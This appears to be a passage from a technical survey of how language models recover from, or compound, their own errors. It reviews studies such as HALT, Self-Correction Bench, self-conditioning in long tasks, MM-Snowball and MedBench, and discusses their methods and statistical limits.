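A model can also learn to stop by itself. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) describes training a model on edited versions of its own answers. For mathematics, medicine and programming, another model finds the first wrong step and replaces that step and everything after it with "Unsure from here". For biographies, the method deletes each false claim and keeps the rest.

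A version of Llama3-70B trained for high accuracy on all four subjects got 87% of its statements right, compared with 51% after ordinary training. But it supplied only 25% of the correct statements that full answers would need, about half as many as the ordinary version. For every ten statements needed, it made roughly 2.5 right statements and 0.4 wrong ones, while the ordinary version made 4.7 right and 4.5 wrong. The high-accuracy version again lost about one true statement for every two false ones it avoided.

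In the three subjects where the model stops, stopping may lose more correct content than the results show. The scoring there counts every step after the first error as wrong, so by definition stopping at that error loses nothing correct. This assumes complete snowballing without testing for it, but a line of code or a medical fact that follows a mistake can still be right.

One baseline removed statements from the end of answers until they were as short as HALT's. On a score from 0 to 1 that combined accuracy and completeness, Llama3-70B scored 0.82 with this baseline and 0.81 with HALT on medical questions. On biographies, it scored 0.12 with the baseline and 0.33 with HALT. Choosing what to leave out made a large difference only on biographies, where HALT removed individual claims rather than stopping at the first false one.

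### Making a claim vaguer

Deleting single claims still loses whatever was true in them. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, replaced uncertain claims with vaguer ones that the model was more confident about. To count the loss, they measured how far a claim narrows down the possibilities:

$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log(\text{number of people the claim fits})}{\log(\text{number of people})}$$

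Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has an information score of 0.39, and "born in England" has a score of 0.28. Changing London to England keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the claim keeps none.

They compared the two methods on five models, including GPT-5.2, at different levels of retained information. Making claims vaguer instead of deleting them reduced the overall measure of error by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on questions about other subjects. Telling the models to match their level of detail to their confidence while writing worked less well than editing claim by claim. At the same level of retained information, its error rate on biographies was 12 points higher.

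These edits show that an uncertain claim does not require discarding the rest of the answer, or even the whole claim. But they came after the model had finished writing, so they do not show whether a vaguer early claim would change what the model writes next.

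## Whether models recover from an early error without help

The corrections discussed so far came from outside the model, from a researcher, an editor or a checking program. A model can also take back its own mistake, with a phrase such as "wait, that's wrong". If it does so before the mistake affects anything else, there are no further errors for an outside correction to prevent.

The earlier formula for the benefit of repair needs only a small change to allow for this. Let $d$ again be the amount by which a false claim raises the next claim's chance of being false, and suppose the model undoes a share $r$ of its false claims before they have any effect. One outside repair then prevents

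$$\frac{(1-r)\,d}{1-(1-r)\,d}$$

later false claims. In a long calculation with $d = 0.8$, that is 4 claims if the model never recovers, but only about 0.09 if it recovers nine times out of ten. In a biography with $d = 0.1$, it is 0.11 at most, so recovery makes little difference. Recovery therefore matters most in the kinds of text where early correction looked most valuable.

A model's ability to recover depends partly on whether it has something to check the claim against. It can recompute a wrong sum from the numbers in the question, or compare a remark about a picture with the picture. The text of a biography doesn't contain the right university, so a model that has written that Elin Sørbakk, the invented chemist, studied in Berlin must have learned in training that she studied in Bergen. The model also needs room to revise, which a reasoning trace provides and a biography usually doesn't.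 Sadi and colleagues found no self-corrections in the 111 answers they studied, but they had selected answers that went on to build on the error.

### The same mistake in two places

A model that leaves a mistake standing may not know the truth, or may know it and carry on anyway. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these by putting the same mistake in two places. In one version, the user's message asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the software writes "The answer is 3" into the model's own reply and lets the model continue. Tsui then measured how often the model reached the right answer, and defined the "blind spot" as

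$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after its own mistake}}{\text{accuracy after the user's mistake}}$$

Across 14 open models that don't reason before answering, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Some individual results show how large the gap can be:

| Model and task | Right after the user's mistake | Right after its own | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, trivial questions | 99.7% | 42.7% | 57% |
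| Claude Sonnet 4, school mathematics | 97.4% | 65.5% | 33% |
| Qwen3-14B, tracking shuffled objects | 99.6% | 9.6% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (a reasoning model), school mathematics | 88.9% | 91.6% | −3% |

The position of the mistake may partly explain the gap on the trivial questions. After writing "The answer is 3", the model has completed its reply and can stop, whereas a mistake in the user's message always gets a new reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who made the mistake from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

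Adding the word "Wait" after the model's mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With Qwen3-32B in its non-reasoning mode, average accuracy over the three main test sets rose from 4.5% to 79.3%, compared with 89.4% in its reasoning mode. So these models could often correct the mistake but didn't without the added word. Because the test sets contain only mistakes, these scores don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

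Training probably explains much of this. In five common datasets used to train ordinary chatbots, the typical answer contains no words like "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction, while in one dataset written by reasoning models, the typical answer contains 170 of them. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from a similar dataset, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

These results also suggest that GPT-4o recovered more easily from the planted errors in Zhao and colleagues' test than it would have from its own errors.

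### Mistakes the model made itself

Nearly all of those mistakes were planted on questions the models could answer. The results were different for errors that models had made on their own. Tsui showed two small models their own factual errors as if a user had written them. Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer in 10.8% of 130 cases, and Qwen2.5-7B in 5.3% of 76. For mathematical errors, the figures for three small models ranged from 4.3% to 9.9% on the full test sets.

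Tsui treats these percentages as a minimum for the share of errors that a model knew enough to catch. Some of the successes could also be luck, since a model that simply tried the same question again would sometimes get it right. The models left about nine in ten of the factual errors uncorrected even when the errors were presented as someone else's. Having a second copy of the same model check the answer, which Tsui suggests might partly solve the problem, would therefore probably leave most factual errors in place, at least with models this small.

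*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion by examining models' internal states. Models can retract their own wrong answers but seldom do, and they fail to when they internally represent the wrong answer as true. Changing that representation changed how often they retracted answers, so the link appears to be causal. This suggests that a model writing about an obscure chemist will leave "Berlin" in the text if it is confident in that answer, however much room it has to revise.

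### A history of wrong sums

Long tasks give errors more time to spread. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a long task in which every step is easy. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the user gives one word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by the fifteenth turn, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this first test, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

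A wrong total makes every later total wrong, so counting wrong totals would exaggerate how far errors spread. Sinha and colleagues instead scored each update separately. If the model's last total was 10 when it should have been 12, and the next number is −5, 5 counts as a correct update.

Accuracy on these updates still fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models tested, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call "self-conditioning". Smaller models lost some accuracy even with an error-free history, which shows that length has a separate effect, and lost more when errors were added.

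This is good causal evidence that errors in a model's history can produce more errors. The case is unusual because a wrong total on turn 40 doesn't make the lookup on turn 100 any harder, and no later step needs a false statement to justify or elaborate on an earlier one. The history looks like the work of someone who gets sums wrong, and the model continues in the same way. But the effect comes from the share of errors across the whole history. One wrong total among 99 earlier turns is an error rate of about 1%, so fixing only the first mistake would probably help very little unless others had followed from it.

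With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models had about the same accuracy on turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Asking ordinary models to work step by step did not stop their accuracy from falling as errors in the history increased.

It is less clear that the reasoning models recovered from the errors. Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning traces and found that the models did not refer back to earlier answers. Ignoring those answers would protect a model from its old mistakes without the model noticing them. But this finding is hard to reconcile with the scoring, which would seem to mark a model wrong if it ignored the last total and recomputed the true one from the full list of words. The result shows that earlier errors need not cause later ones, but not that the models found and fixed any errors.

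Telling models to check their previous total at every turn had mixed results. Gemma 3 models working step by step did better at first, but their accuracy collapsed once the checking had filled their context window. Reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. Hiding all but the most recent turns worked better. This suits a running total, where the model needs only the last figure, but it would remove essential information from most other tasks.

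Sinha and colleagues also examined records of failed runs by AI agents on three more realistic tests. They estimate that something like self-conditioning played a part in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home). The sample contained only failures, so these figures don't measure how often agents recovered from an early mistake.

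### Doubt in reasoning traces

Reasoning models recover most reliably on problems they can solve and check. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* tested nine models on problems that all of them had answered correctly. It disrupted each model's reasoning trace in seven ways, including inserting an invented mathematical fact, and sampled eight continuations after each disruption. In most conditions, the models still solved nearly every problem in at least five of the eight continuations.

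Short expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", were important to these recoveries, and some disruptions led models to write more of them. Rewording the trace without changing its meaning removed many of these expressions, and accuracy fell even though the rewording introduced no errors into the trace. This fits Tsui's result with "Wait". Recovery also takes time and computation, since some disruptions more than tripled the length of the trace.

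The paper also tested whether models could find the first mistake in someone else's reasoning. Two versions of Qwen3-30B, one trained to reason at length and one not, allow a fairly direct comparison:

| Task | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Matching brackets | 15.2% | 38.1% |
| Logical deduction | 57.2% | 76.8% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 76.0% | 76.4% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 82.9% | 83.8% |
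| Sorting words | 2.8% | 50.8% |

Reasoning helped a lot on three of the tasks and hardly at all on the other two, where both versions already did well. In all five, the text contains everything needed to find the mistake. A wrong birthplace can't be found from the text alone, so these results don't measure how well reasoning models recover from errors about obscure people. The corrections that Lu and colleagues inserted had a low success rate, which is less encouraging for errors of that kind.

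### Making the model name its first mistake

If free-form reflection reinforces a model's errors, a stricter format might help. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, tested this with Qwen3-8B on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. The model had up to five attempts. After each failure, it either reflected in its own words or filled in a form, choosing one of five types of error and writing a rule for the next attempt. Zhou instructed the model to identify only the first serious mistake, on the theory that later ones follow from it. The software blocked any token that didn't fit the form.

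The structure did not help. Accuracy was 38% with the form and 50% with free reflection. Of 100 questions, 23 were right with free reflection but wrong with the form, and 11 were the reverse, a difference that would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Zhou had chosen the questions by how free reflection performed on them, taking 55 that it had solved after at least one failure and 45 that it had not solved. Repeating free reflection would have failed on some of the first group and solved some of the second, so the form did not cause all 34 changes.

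The model's diagnoses help explain the poor result. In 96 of the 100 first diagnoses, the model identified the format of its answer as the problem, and in 58 cases it repeated the same diagnosis until it ran out of attempts. Zhou argues that this happened because following a strict format is too demanding for a model this small. A simpler explanation is that the diagnosis was often right. In one example, the system rejected "Three" because the expected answer was "three centuries". The model corrected this at once when it used the form, but repeated "Three" when it reflected freely.

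The system also compared each answer with the correct one and reported the result, so the model didn't have to notice that it was wrong. Even with that help, it rarely identified a mistake in its reasoning. Using a form that requires a model to name its first error doesn't give it the knowledge needed to find that error.

### Conversations about a picture

A false claim can remain in a conversation for many turns. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), the first test of this with images, used only two stages: a description containing a hallucination, then a question about it. *MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six turns and evaluated 11 models on 2,000 conversations.

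In the first two turns, the user asks about objects in the image and their details. In the third, the user asks about something that isn't there as if it were, for example why a non-existent animal is running. The user refers to this thing as "it" or "they" in the fourth turn and asks the model to draw a conclusion from it in the fifth. In the sixth, the user tells the model to look closely at the image again. The table gives the accuracy of six of the models.

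| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | Right on turns 3, 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61% | 2% | 1% | 33% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60% | 57% | 9% | 69% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 51% | 11% | 74% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 47% | 49% | 78% | 23% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65% | 61% | 65% | 76% | 37% |
| Seed-1.6 | 66% | 69% | 63% | 78% | 42% |

Many models rejected the false premise when it first appeared and then accepted it two turns later. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rejection rate fell from 51% to 11%. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to models relying more on the false conversation as it grows and less on the image. But the kind of question also changes from turn to turn. Even in a conversation with no earlier errors, a false premise may be harder to spot when a question only implies it, through the word "it" or a request for a conclusion.

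The false premise also comes from the user, so this is partly a test of whether models contradict people. Models readily corrected a user's mistake in Tsui's study, but there the user offered a wrong answer to a question, which invites checking. Here the user takes the false claim for granted and asks about something else.

The jump at turn 6 shows that the models could still use the image. Jiang and colleagues note that this turn doesn't measure recovery without help, because the user prompts the recovery. The question may also be easier, since nine of the 11 models did better on it than on turn 1, before the user had introduced the false premise. The turn resembles an ordinary user's complaint, and the result suggests that such a complaint can work well when the evidence is still in view.

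Their remedy is meant to produce the same effect without the complaint. When the model seems uncertain, the software feeds the image's features back into the model's middle layers. It also computes what the model would predict from only the image and the latest question, and gives that prediction more weight when the image clearly matters to the answer. Jiang and colleagues say that this significantly reduces the decline, but the gains are small. On turn 5, accuracy rose from 3.15% to 3.50% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 0.50% to 0.65% for LLaVA, or seven and three more correct answers out of 2,000. The largest gain on any turn, 2.15 points for LLaVA, came on turn 6, after the user had already asked the model to look again.

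The remedy from the 2024 study did no better here. The study reported that the remedy removed more than 24% of snowballed errors in two-stage conversations, but in the six-turn version it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on turn 5 by only 0.15 points.

### When the evidence is missing or late

Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the newest models in these studies, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in *MedBench v5*, a test of medical AI. For one part of it, they turned 90 clinical cases into multi-turn conversations and made eight versions of each. One version was unchanged, and the others left out key evidence, added a contradictory statement, delayed test results until a later turn, or combined these changes. Another model judged which claims had no support in the information given so far.

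These changes had little effect on how often models introduced unsupported claims, but they made models more likely to repeat such a claim or use it in later reasoning. Leaving out some evidence and delaying the rest had the worst effect. This makes sense if recovery depends on having evidence to check a claim against. A model that has guessed a test result can correct the guess when the real result arrives, but not if the result is missing.

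Ding and colleagues argue that errors persist mainly because models fail to detect contradictions and update their diagnoses. Their figures for cases with images don't support this very well. In versions with a planted contradiction, the three models tested detected it 73% to 100% of the time. The low detection rates, down to 29% for GPT-5.5, all come from versions without a planted contradiction, so it is unclear what the models missed. GPT-5.5 also made appropriate updates to its diagnosis more often when evidence was missing and delayed (85%) than in the unchanged cases (73%). Each version had only 15 cases with images, so differences like these could easily be due to chance.

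The automatic scoring is another reason for caution. Human ratings of 440 answers from the wider benchmark had a correlation of only 0.26 with the automatic scores. The finding about spread is plausible, but it needs a test in which researchers insert the same unsupported claim into every version and people judge what happens to it.

### Hidden retractions and visible ones

A reasoning model may write in its trace that Sørbakk studied in Berlin, doubt it, and settle on Bergen before it begins its answer. If the trace is hidden, the reader sees only "Bergen", and the number of false claims counted in the answer is zero. Correcting the first mistake in the trace would have reduced computation somewhat but wouldn't have made the answer more accurate.

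Once "Berlin" is in the answer, someone may read and copy it before the model takes it back, because many chatbots display text as they generate it. Even if the model corrects itself immediately, both statements remain in the answer, and a program that splits the text into claims may still count the first one as false. For a reader, an answer that says "Berlin" and then "actually, Bergen" is better than one that goes on to describe Reinholt's laboratory, but worse than one that never mentioned Berlin.

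In the Qwen3 conversations that Sinha and colleagues studied, the software removed each reasoning trace before the next turn but kept the answers. A mistake that appeared only in the trace was therefore gone by the next question, while one in the answer remained for the rest of the conversation. Software can protect the model's later replies by replacing a false answer in the stored history, but a person who has already read that answer still needs to be told it was wrong.
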